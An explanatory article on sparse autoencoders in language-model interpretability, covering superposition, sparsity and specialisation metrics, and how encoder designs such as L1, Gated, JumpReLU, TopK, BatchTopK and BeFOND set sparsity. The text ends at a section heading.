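# What determines sparsity and feature specialisation in sparse autoencoders

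## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what do sparsity and specialisation mean?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of another neural network, usually a language model. It has a single hidden layer, generally much wider than its input, and is trained to reconstruct each activation vector with only a few hidden units active. Each hidden unit, or latent, has its own direction, and the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the active latents' directions. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use SAEs hoping that each latent will represent one concept, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge.

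Sparsity means that few latents fire. Specialisation is the degree to which a latent responds to every occurrence of one feature and to nothing else. A feature is a property that the studied network represents. An SAE can be very sparse even when its latents are not very specialised.

### Neurons and superposition

A neural network turns its input into a series of activation vectors, one at each layer. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Neurons are therefore the obvious units to study, but many are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to Korean text, academic citations, HTTP requests and English dialogue. A neuron like this, which responds to several different concepts, is called polysemantic. We can't tell from its firing alone which of the four was present.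 A monosemantic unit responds to a single concept.

One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Features stored in nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other, because an active feature looks like a slight activation of its neighbours. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important, each on its own axis. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%,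 it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why rarity matters so much, using an example with two features and one dimension. The first feature adds 1 to a number and the second subtracts 1. Reading positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second fails only when both are present and cancel. If each is present independently with probability p, this readout recovers 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 99% when p is 0.01 and 57% when p is 0.3. A linear readout recovers at most half, however rare the features are. So recovering features from superposition takes a nonlinear step, and it works well only if few features are present at once.

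Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie in perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, each feature will affect both neurons, even though the features don't overlap and no information is lost.

In 2026 several researchers disputed that neurons are so hard to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) attributes the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, an image network that supplied some of the best-known examples, to flaws in its architecture and weak interpretability tools rather than to superposition. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reports that neurons in a language model are sparse, predictable and can be described briefly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons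 contribute to the output instead of what makes them fire, and finds that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. This is compatible with the older observations, since a neuron can fire on many unrelated inputs and still add one concept at a time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) finds that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents.

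How sparse a model is depends on its size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

These findings weaken one motive for training SAEs on neurons. They are less relevant to the many SAEs that operate on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. No nonlinearity acts on each coordinate of this vector separately, so Elhage and colleagues see no reason to expect the coordinates to align with features. Researchers who want units there need another way to find directions.

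### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Sparse dictionary learning means finding a set of directions whose sparse sums reproduce the data. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) looked for patterns such that any small patch of a natural photograph would be a sum of a few of them. The method minimised reconstruction error plus a penalty for spreading activity over many coefficients. Most of the resulting 192 patterns were localised and oriented, much like the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex. This method had to solve a new optimisation for every image. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) replaced that step with one matrix multiplication, after which only the k largest hidden activations are kept. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham,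 Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied SAEs to two small language models, and within weeks Bricken and colleagues had decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents. By May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) had trained an SAE with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic.

The arithmetic has changed little since. Let x be an activation vector with D entries, and let the SAE have M latents. The encoder computes how strongly each latent fires:

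$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The encoder subtracts a fixed offset from the activation vector, takes the dot product of the result with each latent's encoder direction (a row of the matrix W_enc), adds that latent's bias, and applies the activation function σ. The simplest σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A latent fires when its entry in z is above zero, so a negative bias sets a threshold that the dot product must exceed.

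The decoder then builds the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j\, d_j$$

Here d_j is the decoder direction of latent j, a column of W_dec. The decoder sums the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its latent's activation, and adds the offset back. The decoder directions form the dictionary, and M is its width. Cunningham and colleagues used the same directions for encoding and decoding. Most SAEs now learn them separately, which helps when features overlap, because an encoder direction can turn away from a neighbouring feature without changing the decoder direction.

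Training adjusts all these weights to minimise a loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second penalises activity in z, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the classic design, S is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' activations. TopK designs drop the second term and keep only the k largest activations, as Makhzani and Frey did. Neither version has a term for meaning, so if a latent comes to stand for one concept, that is a by-product of reconstructing the data from sparse activations.

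A toy example from Shi and colleagues illustrates the equations. Three features lie in a plane, with unit-length directions 120 degrees apart, and an SAE has three latents that match them and no biases. If only the first feature is present, at strength 2, the input's dot products with the three latent directions are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the decoder returns the input exactly. If two features are present at strength 2, the dot products are 1, 1 and −2, so the correct latents activate at half the proper strength. If all three are present at strength 2, they cancel, and no method could distinguish the resulting zero vector from an input with no features.

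### L0, explained variance and cosine similarity

L0 is the number of latents active on one input, averaged over inputs:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\#\{\,j : z_j(x) > 0\,\}\big]$$

L0 doesn't measure how strongly the latents fire. For a language model, the inputs are normally tokens in context, so an L0 of 64 means that 64 latents are active per token on average.

Explained variance measures the quality of the reconstruction:

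$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\operatorname{Var}(x)}$$

Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation around their mean that the SAE reproduces. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always returns the mean vector. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues had up to 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on an average token, and explained at least 65% of the variance. This is a very compact description of the activations, though it may miss up to 35% of the variance.

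Cosine similarity compares two directions u and v:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Researchers use it to compare a latent's decoder direction with a feature's true direction, where they know it, or with the latents of another SAE. What counts as a high value depends on the dimension, since random directions in D dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around 1/√D, or about 0.04 when D is 768. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) built artificial activations by packing 16,384 known feature directions into 768 dimensions, and a feature's nearest neighbour still had an average absolute cosine similarity of only about 0.15. A match of 0.9 between a latent and a feature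 is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Two kinds of sparsity

"Sparse" can describe an input on which few latents fire, or a latent that fires on few inputs. L0 measures the first. The second is the latent's firing rate, the share of inputs on which it is active. The two are linked, because adding up the firing rates p_j of all the latents gives L0:

$$L_0 = \sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j$$

The average firing rate is thus L0 divided by the width. For an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64 it is 64/16,384, or 0.39%. But L0 fixes only the sum, and very different SAEs can share it:

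| How the firing is spread | Latents active on one input | Firing rate of one latent |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 64 | 0.39% for every latent |
| The same 64 latents every time | 64 | 100% for 64 latents, 0% for the other 16,320 |
| All latents at once, on one input in 256 | 16,384 or none | 0.39% for every latent |

All three have an L0 of 64. The SAE in the second row is a poor dictionary because it describes every input with the same 64 directions. Its other latents are dead, meaning that they never fire. In the third row, each latent fires as rarely as in the first, but no input gets a sparse description. Makhzani and Frey raised this problem with earlier methods, which penalised a hidden unit for being active too often across the training set. They called the property these methods encouraged lifetime sparsity, and noted that it does not guarantee a sparse code for each input. Fixing k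 for every input rules out the third row but not the second.

Reconstruction loss discourages the pattern in the second row, because 64 fixed directions can rarely capture much of what varies in a language model's activations. Milder forms occur, however. In the largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues, about 65% of the latents did not fire in a sample of ten million tokens, so the average firing rate among the rest was nearly three times the average over the whole dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found it extremely useful during training to track how many latents were alive and how often each fired.

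Even the first row is weak evidence of specialisation. A latent that fires on 0.39% of inputs might respond to one rare concept, to parts of ten unrelated ones, or to nothing anybody could name. When Bricken and colleagues tried to build language models with interpretable neurons, they pushed sparsity to its limit by allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. Their explanation uses one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss drops to ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the neuron that mixes features. This argument depends on the loss used to train language models, and Bricken and colleagues expected squared reconstruction error, which SAEs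 use, to avoid this particular problem.

### The parts of specialisation

Specialisation breaks down into four things that researchers can measure separately: precision, recall, uniqueness and breadth.

A latent's precision is the share of its firings on which the feature is present, and its recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which it fires. Bricken and colleagues, who call these measures specificity and sensitivity, examined a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, about 600 times the base rate. Precision rose with activation strength, from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% at high activations, so a latent's measured precision depends on the activation threshold.

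Its recall was worse. In a sample of text, the latent missed five instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", and a different Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. (The correlation between the latent's activity and a test for Arabic script, which reflects both kinds of error, was 0.74.) It is hard to say whether this is a defect, because recall depends on the concept chosen for the test. If the network has one feature for Arabic script, the latent has gaps. If the network represents the prefix separately, the latent should not fire on it, and Arabic script is too broad a concept to test the latent against.

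Firing rate constrains precision and recall without settling them. Both sides of the following equation count the inputs on which the latent fires and the feature is present:

$$\text{firing rate} \times \text{precision} = \text{feature frequency} \times \text{recall}$$

A latent that fires on 0.39% of inputs can have a recall of at most 7.8% for a feature that occurs on 5% of inputs, even if its precision is perfect. A latent that fires on every input has perfect recall for every feature, but its precision for each one is just that feature's frequency.

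Measuring these quantities properly requires ground truth, meaning the actual features and the inputs on which they occur, which nobody has for a language model. Cunningham and colleagues instead used an automatic interpretation score. A language model describes a latent from examples of text that activate it, then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used artificial data, for which the ground truth is known. They paired each latent with the feature closest to it in cosine similarity and computed precision and recall for the pair. The best SAE design they tested reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of about 0.88, while logistic regression, a simple classifier trained with the right answers, reached 0.974, so the activations contained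 information that the SAEs did not extract.

Uniqueness measures whether latents duplicate one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find the feature that best matches each latent, count the distinct features, and divide by the number of latents. If four latents have the best matches A, A, B and C, uniqueness is 0.75. Precision and recall don't detect duplicates, because two identical latents can both have perfect scores.

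Breadth is how general the latent's feature is. A latent for animals and a latent for golden retrievers can both be perfectly specialised, although the first will fire far more often. Breadth therefore describes a latent without rating its quality, but it affects the scores on the other measures. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fires almost only on apostrophes, though not on all of them. Two others fire on apostrophes in particular settings, one in words like "I'll" and "they'll", the other in "don't" and "won't". All three are precise but have poor recall when scored against apostrophes in general. The last two would score much better against the narrower features they seem to track, but uniqueness would suffer if all three counted as latents for the same feature.

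## How do the activation function and the penalty set sparsity?

The activation function sets most latents' scores (the dot product plus the bias) to zero. SAE designs differ in where they set the cutoff. In some, the designer chooses the number of active latents, while in others the designer chooses the strength of a penalty on activity and finds out the L0 only after training.

### ReLU with an L1 penalty

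The classic design adds a penalty of λ per unit of activation to the loss. The designer chooses λ, but training determines the resulting L0, so getting an L0 of 64 requires training several SAEs with different values of λ and keeping the one whose L0 is closest.

The L1 penalty favours few latents because reconstructing an input from several latents that point in different directions takes more total activation than using one latent that points along it. Suppose the input is a vector of length 1. A latent that points along it can reconstruct it with an activation of 1, giving a penalty of λ. Two latents at 45 degrees on either side need activations of about 0.71 each, giving a penalty of 1.41λ.

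The trouble is that the penalty also charges for strength. Take one latent with a decoder direction of length 1, and an input that is a times that direction. The correct activation is a, but training minimises

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z \quad \text{over } z \ge 0$$

The derivative with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ/2. If that value is negative, the best allowed choice is zero, so

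$$z = \max\big(0,\; a - \lambda/2\big)$$

With λ = 0.4, the SAE records an activation of 1.0 as 0.8 and sets any activation below 0.2 to zero. Training lowers the recorded value because the loss is 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36 at 0.8, but 0.40 at the correct value of 1.0. This error is called shrinkage. Every activation that stays above zero is reduced by the same 0.2, which is 4% of an activation of 5.0 but two thirds of an activation of 0.3, so weak activations shrink the most proportionally. Raising λ makes the code sparser but also increases the error.

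*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) points out that the ReLU would force a similar compromise even if the penalty did not shrink anything. Suppose a latent has a score of 1.0 when its feature is present and 0.1 when it is absent, because of interference from other features. A plain ReLU lets the 0.1 through as a false positive. Lowering the bias by 0.2 removes the false positive but also reduces the 1.0 to 0.8.

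The L1 penalty can also be lowered without making the activations sparser. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder direction at 1, or by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

### Gated and JumpReLU: separating the decision from the magnitude

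In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues split the encoder into a gate and a magnitude path. The gate outputs 1 if its score is above zero and 0 otherwise. The magnitude path estimates how strong the activation should be, and the SAE multiplies the two outputs. The L1 penalty acts only on the gate's scores, so it can push a gate score down from 1.0 to 0.8 while the magnitude stays at 1.0.

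The two paths share their encoder directions and differ only in scale and bias, which adds two parameters per latent. Because the gate jumps from 0 to 1, it provides no gradient for training. The loss therefore includes an extra term that trains the gate's positive scores to reconstruct the input by themselves through a frozen copy of the decoder. This term increases the computation for each training step by up to 50%.

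To compensate, the researchers gave the ordinary ReLU SAEs 50% wider dictionaries. Gated SAEs still needed about half the L0 for the same fidelity at many of the sites tested in three language models. They also eliminated shrinkage, so their reconstructions were no longer systematically too short.

The L1 penalty affects what latents represent as well as shrinking their activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a trained ReLU SAE, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and learned only a new scale and shift for the magnitudes. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated SAE, so most of the Gated SAE's improvement came from better directions. In blind ratings of 342 latents, however, people scored Gated latents only 0.13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

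A Gated SAE with shared encoder directions is mathematically equivalent to a one-path SAE with a different activation function, the JumpReLU. For a score s and a threshold θ,

$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(s) = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } s > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In *Jumping Ahead*, each latent learns its own threshold, and the penalty is λ times the number of active latents, regardless of how strongly they fire. In the one-latent example, the loss now includes a reconstruction error of a² if the latent is inactive, or a fixed penalty of λ if it fires. To minimise the loss, the latent should fire only when a is greater than √λ, and its activation should then equal a. With λ = 0.04, the cut-off is again 0.2, but an activation of 1.0 stays 1.0.

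A count is harder to train than a sum, because moving a threshold slightly changes nothing for almost every input. What does change smoothly is the average loss over all inputs:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_j} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_j \mid s_j = \theta_j\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_j(\theta_j)$$

Here I_j is the reconstruction error that silencing latent j would add on an input whose score is exactly at the threshold, and p_j(θ_j) is the density of such inputs. The threshold rises if I_j is less than λ on average, and settles where the average equals λ. All latents share the same λ, but each has its own threshold, which depends on the data. In practice, training estimates this slope from the inputs whose scores fall in a narrow window around the threshold. The count penalty gives the other weights no gradient, so they are trained only to reduce reconstruction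 error.

The designer still has to try different values of λ to reach a desired L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained JumpReLU SAEs with the penalty λ(L0/target − 1)², which pushes L0 towards a chosen target.

One study compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. At any given L0 (the average number of latents active per token), JumpReLU did less damage to the model's predictions than Gated, and about as little as TopK or slightly less. JumpReLU and TopK produced more latents than Gated that fire on over 10% of tokens, and such latents tend to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or at most 78 latents. However, 78 latents firing that often would contribute at least 7.8 to L0, so even this small part of the dictionary can account for a noticeable share of the active latents.

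### TopK and BatchTopK: replacing the price with a count

With TopK, the designer sets L0 exactly, and the cut-off for each input is its k-th highest score. TopK does not penalise activation strength, so it has no L1 shrinkage. Its weakness is that it uses the same number of latents for every input, even those that contain very little.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, moved the count from the single input to the batch, the group of inputs that the SAE processes together in one training step. For a batch of n inputs, BatchTopK keeps the n × k highest activations, whichever inputs they come from. Suppose n = 2, k = 2, and four latents have these activations:

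| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 |
| Input B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6 |

TopK and BatchTopK both use four activations in total. If the latents' directions are perpendicular and the scores are accurate, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped scores. That error is 0.51 for TopK, nearly all of it from dropping the 0.7, and 0.06 for BatchTopK.

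During training, the latents that a BatchTopK SAE activates for an input depend on the other inputs in the batch. To remove this dependence after training, the designers average the smallest surviving activation over many batches and use that average as a fixed threshold for all latents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore describes a BatchTopK SAE in use as a JumpReLU SAE with a global threshold. With a fixed threshold, L0 can differ slightly from k. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with k = 320 and measured an L0 of 302. On embeddings from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, k = 140 gave an L0 of 153.

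Fixing the number of active latents is closely related to penalising each one. *Priors in Time* (2025) treats TopK and BatchTopK as penalties whose strength adjusts until the target number of latents is active. TopK has a separate strength for each input, so the penalty per active latent is higher for an input with many features than for a simple one. BatchTopK has a single strength for the whole batch, so the penalty per latent is the same for both inputs, as it is with JumpReLU.

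Bussmann and colleagues found that the number of active latents in their BatchTopK SAEs varied widely, from one on some inputs to more than 80 on others. The marker that opens a text, which carries little information, activated very few. At the same average number of active latents, BatchTopK generally reconstructed activations better than TopK, both on Gemma 2 2B and on GPT-2 Small, an older and smaller language model. Compared with JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error at every k tested but preserved the model's predictions better only at k = 16.

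The number of latents BatchTopK gives an input doesn't necessarily track the input's complexity, though. BatchTopK ranks activations by size, so an input whose activations are all large will get many latents even if several of them are redundant. Stępień and colleagues make this objection and call the variation largely incidental.

### Comparisons at matched L0

Many measures of SAE quality change with L0, so it is hard to compare two designs unless their L0s match. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on the same data in the same order. For each combination of layer, width and design, they targeted L0s of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. The TopK family allows L0 to be set directly, but the designs with a penalty sometimes missed their targets.

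Their measure of fidelity is the loss recovered. They replace the language model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see how well the model still predicts the next token. A score of 1 means no damage, and 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than a vector of zeros. For SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and an L0 below 100, the order from best to worst was:

1. BatchTopK
2. TopK
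3. JumpReLU
4. Gated
5. Matryoshka, a BatchTopK design with nested dictionaries
6. P-annealing, a variant with a modified sparsity penalty
7. ReLU with L1

Between 100 and 500, the first five were nearly level and the last two stayed behind.

JumpReLU's third place conflicts with *Jumping Ahead*, where it matched or beat TopK. The two studies used different models and widths, and *Jumping Ahead* trained on 8 billion tokens, compared with 500 million in SAEBench. Any of these differences could explain the reversal. The ranking among the newer designs is evidently unreliable, but the finding that ReLU with L1 comes last on fidelity is much firmer, since several groups found it independently.

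Fidelity was also a poor guide to performance on the other tests. ReLU trailed on five of the eight metrics, but at an L0 above 200 it was the best at detecting a labelled concept from a single latent. Matryoshka ranked fifth on fidelity but led on five of the eight metrics at L0s between 40 and 200.

Stępień and colleagues ran some of the same tests on SAEs with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 2B, including their own design, SoftSAE. Absorption is the share of a spelling feature, such as "starts with S", that the SAE represents outside that feature's main latents, so lower is better. The bias removal test starts with a classifier that has learned a false cue, such as gender when the task is to tell professions apart. The score is the share of the lost accuracy recovered by deleting two latents. Isolation measures whether deleting ten latents tied to one class harms detection of only that class.

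| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Absorption | Bias removal | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 80 | 80.0 | 0.882 | 0.159 | 0.101 | 0.026 |
| BatchTopK, k = 80 | 75.6 | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.111 | 0.023 |
| Matryoshka, k = 80 | 75.0 | 0.869 | 0.015 | 0.203 | 0.065 |
| SoftSAE, k = 80 | 74.4 | 0.874 | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.017 |
| TopK, k = 320 | 320.0 | 0.927 | 0.048 | 0.131 | 0.174 |
| BatchTopK, k = 320 | 302.3 | 0.928 | 0.072 | 0.145 | 0.062 |
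| Matryoshka, k = 320 | 297.3 | 0.914 | 0.110 | 0.210 | 0.178 |
| SoftSAE, k = 320 | 302.4 | 0.920 | 0.029 | 0.178 | 0.250 |

These scores have no error bars, so gaps of 0.01 mean little, but the large gaps are informative. At k = 80, all four designs explain between 87% and 88% of the variance with nearly the same number of latents, but absorption varies tenfold. Two SAEs can therefore have similar L0 and reconstruction quality while their latents specialise very differently.

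### Letting the input decide the count

SoftSAE uses a separate small network to choose how many activations to keep for each input. This network takes the input's activation vector and predicts a number between zero and twice the designer's k. If it predicts 37, the SAE keeps the 37 highest activations. A penalty applies when the average prediction approaches or exceeds k, so the designer limits the average count across the dataset and the network learns how to vary the count between inputs.

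Choosing the top 37 latents is all-or-nothing, so it provides no gradient for training. SoftSAE therefore starts with a soft version, which gives every latent a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 37. The SAE can get around this limit by carrying information in many latents with tiny weights, so Stępień and colleagues freeze the small network and switch to the hard rule for the last 10,000 of about 146,000 training steps.

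The predicted counts look sensible on image embeddings. Images of single objects on plain backgrounds, many of them birds, get the lowest counts, while cluttered scenes and pictures with text get the highest. But SoftSAE does not improve reconstruction, as it explains slightly less variance than TopK at both settings in the table above. Its advantages in bias removal and isolation appear mainly at an L0 of around 300, and at k = 80 it has the lowest score on both. Training took about 6 hours on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 2.5 hours for the simpler designs.

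Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, do without a target count. Their encoder borrows the attention mechanism of language models. It compares the activation vector with every entry in the dictionary, and a function called sparsemax turns the resulting scores into weights:

$$p_j = \max(0,\; s_j - \tau), \qquad \text{with } \tau \text{ chosen so that } \sum_j p_j = 1$$

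For scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, the threshold τ is 0.4 and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the first score is 2.0 instead, τ rises to 1.0 and only the first latent fires. Several latents therefore fire when their scores are comparable, but a dominant score reduces the other weights to zero. The designer sets neither k nor λ, and trains on reconstruction alone. However, multiplying all the scores by a constant changes how many latents fire, so the arbitrary scale that the model learns for them affects sparsity, as λ otherwise would.

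On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this SAE used an average of 24 latents per input. Wang and colleagues tested the latents by rebuilding CLIP's internal activations from only a few of them per class and checking whether CLIP could still classify the pictures. With ten latents per class, accuracy was 22.2% for a ReLU SAE and 24.1% for a ReLU SAE with the attention encoder. An ordinary encoder with sparsemax reached 39.7%, and the full design, which combines sparsemax with the attention encoder, reached 42.1%. So most of the gain came from sparsemax rather than the attention encoder.

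Most of Wang and colleagues' other comparisons leave the competing designs at default settings, so differences in the results could come from either the design or its L0. One test on food photographs is fairer, because they retrained TopK and BatchTopK with k = 24. With ten latents per class, TopK reached 42.9%, BatchTopK 49.5% and the sparsemax SAE 59.2%.

### Adding a penalty back to TopK

TopK was attractive partly because it made the sparsity penalty unnecessary. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, argue that the two can work together. A TopK SAE ignores any latent that misses the top k on a given input, so nothing in its training discourages a latent from nearly firing on thousands of irrelevant inputs. The researchers tried two penalties on the activations before the selection:

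- The first is an L1 penalty on the latents that were not selected. It pushes near-misses towards zero and leaves the winners alone, so it does not shrink the activations that the SAE uses.
- The second is the sum of the activations divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. Four equal activations give a ratio of 2, and a single activation gives 1, whatever its size. The penalty therefore rewards concentration without rewarding weakness.

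Both penalties skip latents that were not selected for any input in the batch. The reconstruction loss does not counteract a penalty on these latents, so penalising them would leave them dead.

Jacquier and colleagues tested the penalties on embeddings from three image models (a supervised classifier, CLIP and SigLIP2), with 8,192 latents and three random seeds per setting. They scored each latent by how similar the images that activate it are to one another. For the supervised classifier at k = 32, the first penalty raised the average score on ImageNet from 0.346 to 0.474, while explained variance went from 0.776 to 0.780. The share of a latent's firings that belong to its most common class rose from 24% to 38%. The similarity score rose only from 0.498 to 0.526 for CLIP and from 0.586 to 0.594 for SigLIP2. The second penalty usually helped less and tended to leave a few more latents dead.

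This is cleaner evidence than a comparison between architectures, because k, the width and the data stay fixed and reconstruction hardly changes. The tests vary the pressure on activations that never reach the decoder. They covered only images, so it is an open question whether language models would show the same effect.

### Choosing latents over several steps

Most of the encoders above compute each latent's score from a single dot product, independently of the other latents. This causes errors when directions overlap. Suppose two latents have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.6, and the input contains only the first feature, at strength 1. The scores are 1.0 and 0.6, so both latents fire if the threshold is 0.5. An encoder that works in steps can activate the first latent and subtract its contribution from the input. The second latent's score then drops to 0, an effect statisticians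 call explaining away.

In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) analyse on-off features in random noise. They prove that if a feature's direction partly overlaps with another's, no function of a single dot product gives the correct probability that the feature is present, so changing the threshold can't fix the problem. The result covers ReLU, JumpReLU, Gated SAEs with shared directions, and BatchTopK with its fixed threshold. It doesn't apply to TopK, because whether a latent is in the top k depends on all the other scores.

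Their October 2026 design, BeFOND, has no trained encoder. For each input, it starts with a probability that each latent is on, then revises all the probabilities together in repeated steps (ten in the language model tests). The input raises the probability of latents that match it, and active latents lower the probability of others that would explain the same part of the input. A further term pulls each latent back towards its usual firing rate. The designer chooses the strength of this pull, but the usual firing rates come from the data, so the designer again doesn't set L0 directly.

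BeFOND also trains the dictionary with a natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities instead of its raw weights. With ordinary gradient descent, a latent that fires on one input in 1,000 gets average updates a hundred times smaller than a latent that fires on one input in ten. Under idealised conditions, the natural gradient removes this difference, so the dictionary learns rare and common features at the same rate.

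Vafaii and colleagues tested dictionaries of up to 524,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. One test, RAVEL, measures whether editing latents can change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. At the largest width, BeFOND scored 0.827 and BatchTopK scored 0.748 after training on the same 50 million tokens. BeFOND was right 78.9% of the time when detecting concepts from a single latent, and Matryoshka was right 77.4% of the time.

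BeFOND's advantage probably depends on its dictionary learning rule as much as on its multi-step inference. Another multi-step method in the same study used a conventional learning rule for the dictionary and scored 0.685 on RAVEL, well below one-pass BatchTopK. Other multi-step encoders, including Matching Pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, have had mixed results on language models. Choosing latents more carefully seems to help only when the dictionary is good.

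### The mechanisms side by side

| Mechanism | What the designer sets | What varies by input | Known bias or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Price per unit of activation, λ | Number of active latents | Shrinks every activation and leads to worse directions |
| Gated | Price on the gate's scores, λ | Number of active latents | Up to 50% more computation per training step |
| JumpReLU | Price per active latent, λ, or a target L0 | Number of active latents | More latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated |
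| TopK | Exact count, k | Cut-off score | Same count for simple and complex inputs |
| BatchTopK | Average count, k | Number of active latents | Favours inputs with large activations; L0 drifts from k after training |
| SoftSAE | Budget for the average count, k | Count, predicted by a small network | Slower training; slightly less explained variance than TopK on Gemma 2 2B |
| Sparsemax attention | Neither a count nor a price | Threshold and number of active latents | Weights must add up to 1; sparsity depends on the scale of the scores |
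| TopK with an added penalty | Count, k, and penalty strength, λ | Cut-off score | The ratio penalty tends to leave more latents dead |
| BeFOND | Strength of the pull towards usual firing rates | Number of active latents, settled over several steps | Repeated steps cost computation; on-off latents do not represent strength |

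## How do dictionary size and structure decide what each latent responds to?

Two SAEs with the same activation function and L0 can still divide up the activations differently if one has more latents. Latents in a narrow dictionary tend to be broad or mixed because a small number of them must cover all the activations. Widening the dictionary makes room for very specific latents, and optimising for sparsity favours these even where the network represents something more general.

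### Splitting and composition

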